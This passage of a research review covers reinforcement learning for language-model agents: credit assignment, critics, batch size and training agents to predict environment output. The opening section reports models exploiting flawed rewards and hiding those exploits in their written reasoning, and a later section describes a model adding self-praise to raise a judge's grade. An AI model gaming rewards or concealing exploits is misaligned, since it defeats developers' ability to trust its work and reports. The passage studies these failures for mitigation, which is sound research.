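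Some developers limit how much the step score can affect the total. FAULT, for example, caps penalties so that a failed attempt can't outscore a successful one. The cap helps only in groups that contain both successes and failures. If every attempt fails, the step penalties alone determine which attempts look better, so nothing corrects an error in the diagnosis. Step rewards are also most useful in these all-failure groups.

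Zhu and colleagues also base the penalty on errors per turn, because penalizing the total would reward an agent for giving up early. But an agent can lower its error rate by adding harmless turns. That doesn't seem to have happened on ALFWorld, where FAULT's attempts became shorter than GRPO's.

None of these limits fixes a flawed outcome reward, so developers also repair the environments. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes such as restricting access to certain files cut exploitation by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing task success. Large training runs have many more environments to check. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained across 147 environments and lists exploits that include lookup tables and solutions that agents could recover from the environment.

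Others try to change how the model responds to flaws that remain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected exploits with prompts that describe exploitation as acceptable. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the flaw. In the multi-turn coding tasks of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training a model's character beforehand did not prevent exploitation.

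Penalties depend on detection, and they can teach a model to hide its exploits. Hu and colleagues found that models often concealed exploits even without such a penalty. Across their four models trained on documents, the share of exploits whose written reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, therefore try to predict before a run begins when exploitation will become common, so that developers can choose a safer training recipe. The starting rate of exploitation was not enough to predict this, and the timing varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that the next will also be free of it.

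## How much does poor credit assignment hold agents back?

Even a flawless reward gives the agent only a single number per attempt. Spreading that number over every action mainly adds noise. How much this matters depends on how fast the noise grows with task length and whether the developer can run enough attempts to average it out.

### One score times many actions

Let $X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the direction in which the model's weights must move to make action $t$ more likely. In the basic form of RL, an attempt with $H$ actions and final reward $r(\tau)$ contributes

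$$\hat g = r(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t$$

to the update. One score multiplies a sum over all the actions, so each action adds its own push to the weights whether or not it affected the result.

At any given turn, $X_t$ averages to zero over the actions the model might have chosen, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely. This is true whatever happened earlier in the attempt, so the pushes from different turns are uncorrelated and their squared sizes add up:

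$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \le CH$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of one push. A reward between 0 and 1 can't enlarge the sum, so the variance of $\hat g$ is also at most $CH$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent attempts divides the variance by $B$.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare this noise with the true gradient $g$, which is the average of $\hat g$ over all possible attempts. Their noise scale is

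$$\nu = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|g\|^2} \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

A batch must be much larger than $\nu$ for its update to point reliably in the right direction. If $\|g\|$ doesn't shrink as tasks get longer, the bound grows linearly, so going from 50 to 100 actions roughly doubles the number of attempts it implies. Zhang makes a similar argument in the credit-assignment survey, estimating that the per-action signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one.

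### When every step has to be right

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) reach a far more pessimistic result for tasks that fail if any step is wrong. Their example is a chain of arithmetic problems in which each answer is used in the next problem and the reward depends only on the last answer. If the model gets each step right with probability $q$, it solves a chain of $H$ steps with probability $s_H = q^H$.

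When $s_H$ is small, nearly every attempt scores 0 and contributes almost nothing, while a fraction $s_H$ of attempts contribute a push of roughly fixed size. The average push is then proportional to $s_H$, and so is its variance. For $N$ attempts, the squared average divided by the variance gives

$$\mathrm{SNR} \propto N\,\frac{s_H^2}{s_H} = N s_H$$

At 90% success per step, the chance of completing the chain is about 0.005 for 50 steps and 0.00003 for 100, so doubling the length takes about 190 times as many attempts to get an equally reliable update. At 100 steps the agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so in almost every group of eight, all the attempts fail and the group provides no learning signal. The improvement available from a perfectly accurate update also shrinks, in proportion to $s_H^2$.

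The two results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about the true gradient. Wei and colleagues assume that it doesn't shrink with length, and note that their bound would grow faster than linearly if it did. In their simulated control tasks the gradient grew with length, probably because the score sums rewards over the whole episode and so credits partial success. In the arithmetic chains, the gradient shrinks along with the chance of finishing. Motwani and colleagues also assume that each step depends on its own set of parameters, apart from one shared skill. That assumption doesn't explain the severity of their result, since even for the shared skill they find that the signal-to-noise ratio scales with $N H s_H$, an improvement of only a factor of $H$.

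Most agent tasks lie between these extremes. Agents can often undo their mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 3.4 errors even in successful ALFWorld attempts. An error rate of 10% per turn therefore needn't reduce the success rate to $0.9^H$. But when a checker accepts only a finished job, success becomes rarer as the job gets longer, so linear growth is probably too optimistic for hard tasks.

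The exponential problem can also be avoided without better credit assignment. Even if every correct step earned its own reward, an agent would learn little about step 80 until it could regularly reach it. Step rewards help because the agent masters the early steps first and then moves on to later ones. Motwani and colleagues show that outcome rewards can produce the same progression if training starts with short chains and gradually lengthens them. Under their assumptions, both approaches need batches that grow only linearly with $H$.

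One test of this used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chains of school-level problems. The untrained model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. Training only on chains of that length lowered that rate to 1.5%, while the same amount of training on gradually longer chains raised it to 9.8%. Both runs rewarded correct final answers, and neither assigned credit to individual steps. The problems were single-turn and success remained low, but a shortage of successes to learn from held the model back.

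### Critics and batch size

A critic, as PPO uses it, is the oldest remedy for noisy credit. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update follows the true gradient by

$$\cos(\hat g_B, g) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means its direction is unrelated to the right one. The constant $c$ is the cosine a method would reach with unlimited attempts, which is 1 for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. A critic can lower the noise scale by predicting part of the score in advance. But if training relies on the critic's estimates instead of actual outcomes, the critic's errors lower $c$, and more attempts won't correct this. A critic should therefore help most with small batches.

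On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, GRPO's measured noise scale rose 28-fold, from 144 to 4,032, as episodes lengthened 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200. Most of the rise came between 5 and 25 actions. With a batch of 128 attempts, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.69 at 5 actions but only 0.18 at 200. Reaching about 0.7 at 200 actions takes a batch of roughly 4,000.

Wei and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, giving each method 200 updates. The table shows each method's average score on two terminal benchmarks. The starting model scored 18.0.

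| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on the critic | PPO, less reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic adds three to six points in the smaller batches but makes no measurable difference in the largest. PPO with 128 attempts per update did slightly better than GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand took about 50 more GPU-hours, but PPO's total is still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO reaches the same score as PPO with 18–29% less compute.

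Each entry comes from one training run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The critic could see the grading tests and the target state, but the agent could not. In mathematics, a critic with such privileged information led to about the same accuracy as one without it, but Wei and colleagues don't report that comparison for terminal agents.

The batch size at which a critic stops helping depends on the task and the length of its episodes. On Pendulum, where the agent must swing up and balance a pole, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 attempts per update when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. GRPO compared less well with PPO on the more complicated HalfCheetah task at every episode length.

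A critic may help for reasons other than identifying good actions. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tried PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline and still credits or blames each action for everything that happens after it. This version performed almost exactly as well as the one that relied lightly on the critic, so reducing variance seems to have mattered more in these tasks than separating the effects of individual actions.

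### Finding out what an action contributed

Success rates can't show whether a method credited the right actions, and some experiments, such as SPA's, don't measure this directly. The most reliable check is to reset the environment to the moment before an action, try a different action, and compare the outcomes.

In the failed terminal attempt described earlier, the agent overwrote a configuration file at turn 3. A researcher could restore a snapshot from just before that turn and run 16 continuations in which the agent overwrites the file and 16 in which it reads the file instead. If 1 continuation succeeds after overwriting and 7 succeed after reading, the estimated effect of overwriting the file rather than reading it is 1/16 − 7/16, or about −0.38.

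Zhang proves that such an estimate is correct on average if both branches start from the same effective state and continue under the same policy, time limit and checker. The snapshot must include everything that affects the outcome, such as files and running processes, so feeding the old transcript back to the model isn't enough. An action has no single true credit, because its credit depends on the alternative action and on how well the agent acts afterwards.

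Without replay, a text log can leave even the sign of an action's effect unknown. The survey demonstrates this with an abstract hidden variable, which could be a program's cache that is out of date half the time. The log never mentions the cache, but through some unrecorded channel the agent clears it exactly when it is out of date. Every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds could produce this log:

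- In one, an outdated cache makes the tests fail, and clearing a fresh one does no harm. Clearing the cache raises the chance of success by one half on average.
- In the other, an outdated cache does no harm, but clearing a fresh one makes the tests fail. Clearing the cache lowers the chance of success by one half.

The logs are identical, so no method that sees only the text, the actions and the rewards can tell the two worlds apart.

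This exact situation is unlikely in ordinary RL training, because the model's choice depends only on random sampling and text that the log can record. Comparing actions taken after identical text would therefore rule out hidden influences on the choice. But complete texts almost never repeat, so methods that compare logged actions must group situations that are only partly alike. GiGPO, for instance, groups turns by the current observation and ignores the history, so the history can become a hidden influence. Scores from a model that reads the transcript are only predictions of an action's effect, and they need to be checked against replay.

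### Checking step credit against replay

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026, not the Chenchen Zhang who wrote the survey) reports one such check on ALFWorld. The audit took 172 turns from 43 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each turn, it restored the environment, tried the original action and four alternatives, and ran 16 continuations of each. It then repeated everything with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total.

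If replay is to serve as a standard for judging other methods, the two sets of replays should agree. The sizes of their estimated effects matched fairly well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the turns, was 0.33, probably because a few turns had large effects while most had effects close to zero, whose order was mostly chance. The ranking was more consistent within individual attempts, with a median correlation of 0.60 where one could be computed. But 16 continuations per action established that the original action was better or worse than the alternatives for only 3 of the 172 turns.

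The audit also compared two kinds of step credit with an earlier, smaller set of replays. In one, a 72-billion-parameter language model rated each turn good, neutral or bad. The other, adapted from HCAPO, measured how likely an action looked once the outcome was known. Their median rank correlations with replay were 0.11 and 0.02, and only the judge's was distinguishable from zero. The true correlations are probably higher, because the earlier replays used only three continuations per action and were very noisy.

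A more practical test was whether step credit could show where a failed attempt went wrong. For 30 failures, the audit took the turn with the lowest hindsight score, replaced its action with the alternative that had done best in the first set of replays, and measured success in the second set. Success was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the agent repeated its original action at that turn. However, the advantage over the same procedure at a randomly chosen turn was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the measured improvement came from having a tested alternative, and the experiment was too small to show whether the score helped find the right turn.

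### The same click, credited and blamed

GiGPO's credit is noisy for a simpler reason: it often rests on very few attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight attempts reach. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. Without discounting, GiGPO gives each success an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. Action A therefore averages −0.05, and the update favours action B, which has +0.38 from a single success.

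As the agent improves, it comes to prefer one action in each state and tries the others only occasionally. As a result, the share of repeated states in which some actions were tried only once and others several times rose from 9% to 28% during training.

Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, pulls the estimated value of rarely tried actions towards the average for the state. It then standardises these estimates, which largely undoes the correction in the example above. By the paper's formulas, B would still get a step credit between +1.0 and +1.4, however strong the pull. A second component protects the agent by multiplying the step credit by the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. That share is about 2% in the example, so B's final credit is at most 0.03.

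Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive almost the same multiplier from first principles. They ask which weight $w$ brings the noisy step advantage as close as possible, in mean squared error, to the true one. For a state $s$ the answer is

$$w^*(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ and $R$ is the return that follows. The numerator measures how much the choice of action matters. The extra term in the denominator measures how much returns vary when the action is the same. If action A succeeds in three of four attempts and action B in one of four, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.1875 remains within each action. The weight is then 0.25, so AdaStep uses a quarter of the step credit.

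Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which an agent clicks the same correct snack flavour in two successful attempts. It completes the purchase in 8 steps in total in one attempt, but returns to the search results after the click and takes 23 in the other. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, it assigns the click an advantage of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, even though only the agent's later actions made the second attempt longer. AdaStep assigns the click +1.07 and +0.35, respectively.

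AdaStep and ECPO both score higher than GiGPO without any additional attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep raised the success rate from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. ECPO gained 1.1 and 2.3 points with a model of that size, and 5.2 and 7.3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Since both methods start from GiGPO's step credit, these gains are good evidence that noise in that credit was holding the agents back.

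The two papers differ, however, on what to do when there is little evidence. AdaStep can estimate its weight only when at least two actions have two or more trials each. Otherwise it keeps GiGPO's credit in full, so it would leave the lucky action B's credit unchanged. When Wang and colleagues instead dropped the step credit in such cases, success on ALFWorld fell from 97.6% to 92.2%. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues' diagnosis, because many of these states are probably less lopsided than their example, but it suggests that unreliable credit is often better than none.

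Wang and colleagues' baselines also qualify the case for critics. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 43% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80% for GRPO. Wei and colleagues trained their critics for language models in advance, and PPO's advantage may depend on such training.

### Spreading credit or concentrating it

A developer might go further and replace the shared score with credit only for turns that made visible progress. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*Coverage, Not Targeting*, 2026) tested this on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers by looking up and changing records in a database. They collected one batch of attempts by Qwen3-14B, trained separate copies of the model on it for one update each, and tested each copy on new tasks. Because every copy learned from the same attempts, differences in exploration can't explain the results.

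| Training signal | Graded score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, shared by all turns | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, shared by all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credited to the turns that made it | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credited to random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting only the turns that made measurable progress did worse than crediting every turn, and no better than crediting turns at random. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came at a single turn, when the agent changed the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, most of which looked up the customer, the order or the product. The lookups changed nothing, so this method gave them no credit, even though the final change was impossible without them.

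The confidence interval for the comparison between progress turns and random turns runs from −0.07 to +0.10, which doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the loss from concentrating credit. A single update also can't show what would happen over a full training run. The finding that concentrating credit hurts is better supported, since Zhou and colleagues reproduced it on another benchmark and with a Llama-based agent. In a simulation of tasks with long chains of dependent steps, targeted credit did better only when the checker could verify more than about 80% of the necessary steps, compared with the roughly 15% it can verify in the retail tasks.

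This is a reason not to replace the trajectory's advantage, but most step-level methods don't replace it. GiGPO and TRACE, for example, add step credit to the trajectory's advantage, which every turn still receives, so the lookups would receive it too.

The largest difference in the table is the gain from scoring partial progress instead of pass or fail, which has nothing to do with dividing credit among turns. A progress score with only three levels kept 96% of that gain. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to groups in which every attempt failed, where attempts can still differ in partial progress but all get the same pass-or-fail score.

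### Credit, variance, exploration or compute?

The strongest sign that step-level methods gain by crediting the right turns comes from GACA. It lost most of its gain on ALFWorld when its developers shuffled its weights among the turns of each attempt. A shuffle by Zhou and colleagues, who based credit on database progress, made no visible difference. The two results are compatible because GACA compares what happened after different actions in the same state, while database progress shows little beyond when the final change took place.

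Other gains on the same benchmarks have different causes. The extra groups that GiGPO could use in Zhu and colleagues' count trained the agent only to finish faster, which is useful when turns are limited but doesn't help find the mistake in a failed attempt. FAULT and DM-PRM had help from a stronger model, and Self-Credit's agents made much longer searches than GRPO's, so better credit assignment can't account for all of their gains.

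Much of the remaining gain may come from reducing variance, which more attempts per update would also do. Fan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used 128 attempts per update. That was the smallest batch in Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, and the critic had a clear lead at that size. Xiaomi used about 25,000 for MiMo-V2.6. At that scale, a method that only reduces noise should gain much less than the published benchmarks suggest, unless the tasks are also much longer. Repeating Wei and colleagues' batch-size comparison with GiGPO in place of the critic would show how much of GiGPO's lead remains at larger batch sizes.

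Poor credit assignment holds agents back in small training runs, where it can lower scores by several points or multiply the number of attempts needed. The evidence that it limits large runs is much weaker. When an agent almost never completes a task, the more urgent problem is that there are hardly any successes to assign credit for. A better starting model, easier tasks or a reward for partial progress may then help more than dividing the final score more finely.

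## Does learning to predict the environment help outside grid worlds?

SPA's gains came mainly from small grid games. The text an agent gets from a terminal or an online shop is longer, more varied and partly random. Researchers have since tried prediction training in such environments, either before RL or as part of it.

### Prediction before RL

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations. At each step the model proposes alternatives to the expert's action, and the environment returns the result of each one. The model then trains on these results together with the expert's actions. On ALFWorld, success rose from 78.1% with plain imitation to 82.8% with this method in familiar rooms, and from 64.1% to 70.3% in new ones. In a later reproduction, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* found a gain of less than one point in either setting,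 although its imitation baseline was stronger (84.9% and 77.6%).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested prediction as a first stage before SFT and RL. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent with SFT and then RL. They trained another copy to predict the environment's responses first, then put it through the same two stages. The second copy had a higher success rate on ALFWorld and SciWorld, with a reported gain of 15% on SciWorld. Because they compared only these two sequences, the gain could partly come from extra training on text from the environment. They also collected their prediction data with GPT-4o, so the model may have picked up some of a stronger agent's habits.

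Their paper is more informative about how well language models can predict. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted the next observation exactly 99.9% of the time on ALFWorld, 98.6% on SciWorld, 79.1% on WebShop and 48.9% on StableToolBench, a collection of calls to online tools. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, however, the model also received the simulator's initial configuration, which can include details an agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

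An exact match is a stricter target than an agent needs. Whether a countertop holds "fork 1" or "fork 2" rarely matters to the task. RWML, the method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, therefore rewards predictions for having roughly the right meaning. The agent first collects its own attempts. It then reads the history and the next action, reasons about what will happen, and writes a prediction $\hat s$. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares the prediction with the real observation $s$:

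$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\big(E(\hat s),E(s)\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On ALFWorld, $\tau$ is 0.2, so a prediction earns the reward if its cosine similarity to the real observation is above 0.8. GRPO trains the model on this reward, then a separate stage of ordinary RL trains it on task success. On τ²-bench, RWML scores predicted tool responses by how much their wording overlaps with the real responses instead of by embedding similarity, because an embedding hardly changes when one field of a database record is missing. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

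| Training | ALFWorld, all | ALFWorld, new rooms | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Token-by-token prediction (SFT) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| RL on task success | 81.0 | 79.2 | 38.0 |
| SFT prediction, then RL | 80.4 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then RL | 87.9 | 90.1 | 43.7 |

RWML alone more than doubled success on ALFWorld without using task scores. To check that the gain came from prediction, its developers trained another copy of the model on the same attempts and rewarded it only for well-formed output. That copy reached just 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-bench.

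The τ²-bench results depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3-235B played the customer during RL and for the scores in the table. With GPT-4.1 as the customer and a higher limit on turns, RWML alone scored 45.3%, and adding RL raised this to 46.0%. That is a gain of 0.7 points, compared with 4.9 with Qwen3-235B. Each score has an error of about three points, so this is only a hint that some of RL's gain was specific to the training customer. Plain RL scored 38.0% in the same test, so the benefit of learning to predict carried over better than the gain from adding RL.

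Token-by-token prediction nearly destroyed the model's ability to act on ALFWorld, and RL afterward only brought its performance up to that of plain RL. SPA and Li and colleagues also used token-by-token prediction but reported gains. A likely reason for the difference is that the SFT comparison trained on observations with the reasoning left empty, while SPA's training text included the agent's reasoning and moves, and Li and colleagues retrained their model as an agent before RL. After training on ALFWorld, the SFT version also lost 10.1 points on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, while RWML lost 2.4. This resembles the earlier finding that SFT before RL can make abilities outside its data easier to lose.

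*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) reports the largest experiment, which used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single observations in terminals, search engines, software repositories and other environments. The model called no tools during this training and received no further training before it was tested as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its score on BFCL v4, a function-calling test that the training data did not cover, rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

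The agent's reasoning suggests how prediction might help. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before prediction training, the model wrongly expected a change to the delivery route to fix this and tried variations until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the recipient before looking up the route, and changed the list of valid recipients instead. Across TerminalBench-2.0, the share of explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

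But the starting model had been through SFT and no world-model training, and the experiment has no equivalent of RWML's format-only control. The same amount of RL on some other reasoning task might also have improved the agent. The experiment also didn't follow the prediction training with RL on task success, so it can't show what learning to predict adds to that kind of RL.

### ECHO: predicting the terminal during RL

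ECHO (May 2026) trains on the terminal output that GRPO already has in every attempt. Shrivastava and colleagues add one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The new term raises the probability of the text that the terminal printed. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of all observation tokens, and $\mathcal{O}'$ excludes the surrounding program's warnings about malformed commands, which the model memorises within about 60 steps. ECHO needs no additional attempts or second pass because the model already computes probabilities for the whole transcript.

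In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts solved the task. The terminal agent described earlier overwrote a configuration file, after which the program no longer started. Even if every attempt in its group fails, ECHO trains the model to predict the resulting error message after that command. This doesn't teach the model that the error is bad, so it still needs the reward to learn to prefer one command over another. But the same weights produce both the predictions and the commands, so a model that has learned to keep track of which files it has damaged can use that information when it chooses its next command.

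Shrivastava and colleagues trained three starting models for 500 steps, with 16 attempts per task. One had already gone through SFT on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model. The table gives success rates in percent. The held-out tasks resemble the training tasks, and TBLite is an easier alternative to TerminalBench-2.0 (TB2).

| Starting model | Training | Held-out tasks | TBLite | TB2 Pass@1 | TB2 Pass@5 |
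|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 34.2 | 4.9 | 1.57 | 4.49 |
| | GRPO | 54.9 | 9.5 | 2.70 | 8.99 |
| | ECHO | 63.7 | 11.4 | 5.17 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-8B after expert SFT | None | 38.5 | 6.0 | 5.62 | 12.36 |
| | GRPO | 63.5 | 11.6 | 7.64 | 17.98 |
| | ECHO | 73.1 | 12.9 | 7.87 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 35.3 | 5.7 | 4.27 | 12.36 |
| | GRPO | 60.3 | 9.8 | 5.17 | 13.48 |
| | ECHO | 65.0 | 15.1 | 10.79 | 19.10 |

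ECHO roughly doubles GRPO's Pass@1 on TerminalBench-2.0 for the two models without expert SFT, but the absolute numbers are small. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model succeeded 12 times out of 445 with GRPO and 23 times with ECHO, and the 14B model went from 23 successes to 48. After expert SFT, the count rose from 34 to 35. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, which makes it about 2.1 points for the difference between two independent scores. The 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is more than twice that error. The 8B model's gain of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than the error, though its improvement on the other benchmarks makes the gain more believable.

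They suggest that expert demonstrations and ECHO partly overlap because both teach the model how terminals respond. On their own benchmarks, ECHO without demonstrations does about as well as GRPO with them. If the overlap were that large, ECHO should add little after SFT, but on the held-out tasks it adds 9.6 points after SFT and 8.8 without it. The missing gain on TerminalBench-2.0 may therefore be due to chance or specific to that benchmark. It is also slightly unclear which prediction weight was used for the SFT model, since the main text gives 0.05 for every run and the appendix lists 0.02 for that model.

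ECHO made the models better at predicting terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this on attempts by a different model, Qwen3-32B, so familiarity with a model's own behavior couldn't account for a low loss. On held-out tasks, the 8B model's loss per token of terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 75% to 93%. GRPO alone raised task success by 20 points but hardly changed the loss, so an agent can evidently get much better at terminal tasks without getting better at predicting the terminal.

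In a further experiment, they trained their best 8B model for another 100 steps using only the prediction loss and no reward. Success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, 5.2 on a set of mixed terminal tasks and 10.0 on Python scripting tasks, but fell by 3.9 on TBLite. They suspect that Python errors show directly what the agent should change, while the output in TBLite is less closely tied to the next action. The figures are the best results during each run, which makes them look better. The starting model had also already trained with rewards for 500 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone can produce a competent agent.

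### PaW: a gentler loss with a larger weight

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, also add a prediction loss to RL, but they designed it for observations that nobody could predict. A search page in WebShop contains random product codes and brand names. ECHO's loss, cross-entropy, pushes hardest on exactly these tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the strength of the push on that token's score is

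$$1-p \ \text{ for cross-entropy}, \qquad p(1-p) \ \text{ for PaW's loss, } 1-p$$

When the model gives a product code a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.99, and PaW's loss does so with a strength of about 0.01. PaW also ignores any token whose probability is already above 0.2. Its training is therefore meant only to make the true observation plausible to the model, and Lu and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions become. They train on the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain of its action, because it has less to learn from its routine actions.

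The weight on the prediction loss depends on how well a group of attempts did:

$$\lambda_g = 1 - \frac{\bar R_g}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R_g$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The weight is about 1 if every attempt fails, 0.75 if two of eight succeed, and 0 if all succeed. Prediction therefore has the most influence when every attempt fails, which is when GRPO has the least to learn from.

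With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised GRPO's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.0 and 4.0 points, about the size of the variation between runs. PaW increased training time by about 2%.

The most striking case is Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, which GRPO alone left at 4.0% because the model almost never earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, the model began to succeed after some training, which gave RL successes to reinforce, and it finished at 62.2%. SFT on a few demonstrations might also have produced those first successes, but PaW used only the agent's own failed attempts.

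### Rewarding predictions or training on them

SPA kept prediction out of the RL stage and suggested that a prediction reward interferes with the task reward. ECHO and PaW gained from prediction during RL. These results are compatible because SPA tested prediction as a reward, whereas ECHO and PaW use it as a loss.

With a prediction reward, the agent writes a prediction, something scores it, and RL uses the score to make the whole attempt more or less likely. Suppose two attempts at a task both fail, but the first contains good predictions and earns a bonus of 0.5. In a group of these two, GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Every command in the first attempt becomes more likely, including the ones that made it fail. Methods that assign credit by turn can limit this effect. With a prediction loss, both attempts keep an advantage of 0, and the model trains directly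 on what the terminal printed in each. The correct text is known, so the agent can't benefit from writing a vague description that satisfies a judge.

A prediction loss can still interfere with learning the task, because both objectives change the same weights. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$, the weight on the prediction loss, in ECHO. Below 0.01 the loss had no reliable effect, and from 0.01 to 0.05 it helped. At 0.1 the agent's performance levelled off or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed into producing terminal output that was easy to predict but useless for the task.

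This collapse is surprising, because the loss treats each attempt as fixed and contains no term that favours predictable commands. A plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which heavy training on terminal text disturbs how the model chooses commands, its attempts become repetitive, and training on those attempts disturbs its choices further. With a small weight on the prediction term, the reward stays strong enough to correct the drift. The term also shrinks as the model's predictions improve. At a weight of 0.05, a fall in the loss from 0.29 to 0.07 reduces the term's contribution from about 0.015 to 0.004.

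PaW's prediction loss can have 20 times the weight of ECHO's because unpredictable tokens hardly affect it. When Lu and colleagues replaced this loss with cross-entropy, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO without any prediction. They kept the large weight, so this result doesn't contradict ECHO. It suggests that what matters is the prediction loss's total effect on the model, which depends on its weight, its form and the amount of noise in the observations.

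None of these studies compared the same prediction loss before and during RL on the same model, so the best timing remains open. Prediction during RL can train on data from the current agent. This could matter because predictions are most reliable in the kinds of situation that the training attempts reached, and an agent that improves during RL starts to reach others. Li and colleagues let agents plan inside a learned world model of SciWorld, then replayed their actions in the real environment. When the world model had trained only on GPT-4o's attempts, the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded in these replays 0.49 times as often as it did when acting in the real environment directly. With the same amount of training data from four different agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. The advantage of prediction before RL is that its loss can't conflict with the reward, so it needs no carefully chosen weight.

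### How prediction training goes wrong

Models can exploit rewards for prediction, as they can any other learned reward. In its RL stage, *Qwen-AgentWorld* used a language model to grade each prediction on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grade without making the predictions more accurate. In response, *Qwen-AgentWorld* required exact matches wherever the output is fully determined, such as the contents of a file, and based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules.

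Two other rewards worked poorly. For the first, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model barely learned. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge's answer was close to arbitrary, so good predictions often went unrewarded. For the second, the judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the original model was closer to the truth. Learning was slow because the judge wavered between plausible answers.

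Training also collapsed quickly when they cut each trajectory into several prediction tasks, which all began with the same long history. They compare this to the Echo Trap in *RAGEN*, where the agent's rewards stop varying. Using only one turn from each trajectory prevented the collapse.

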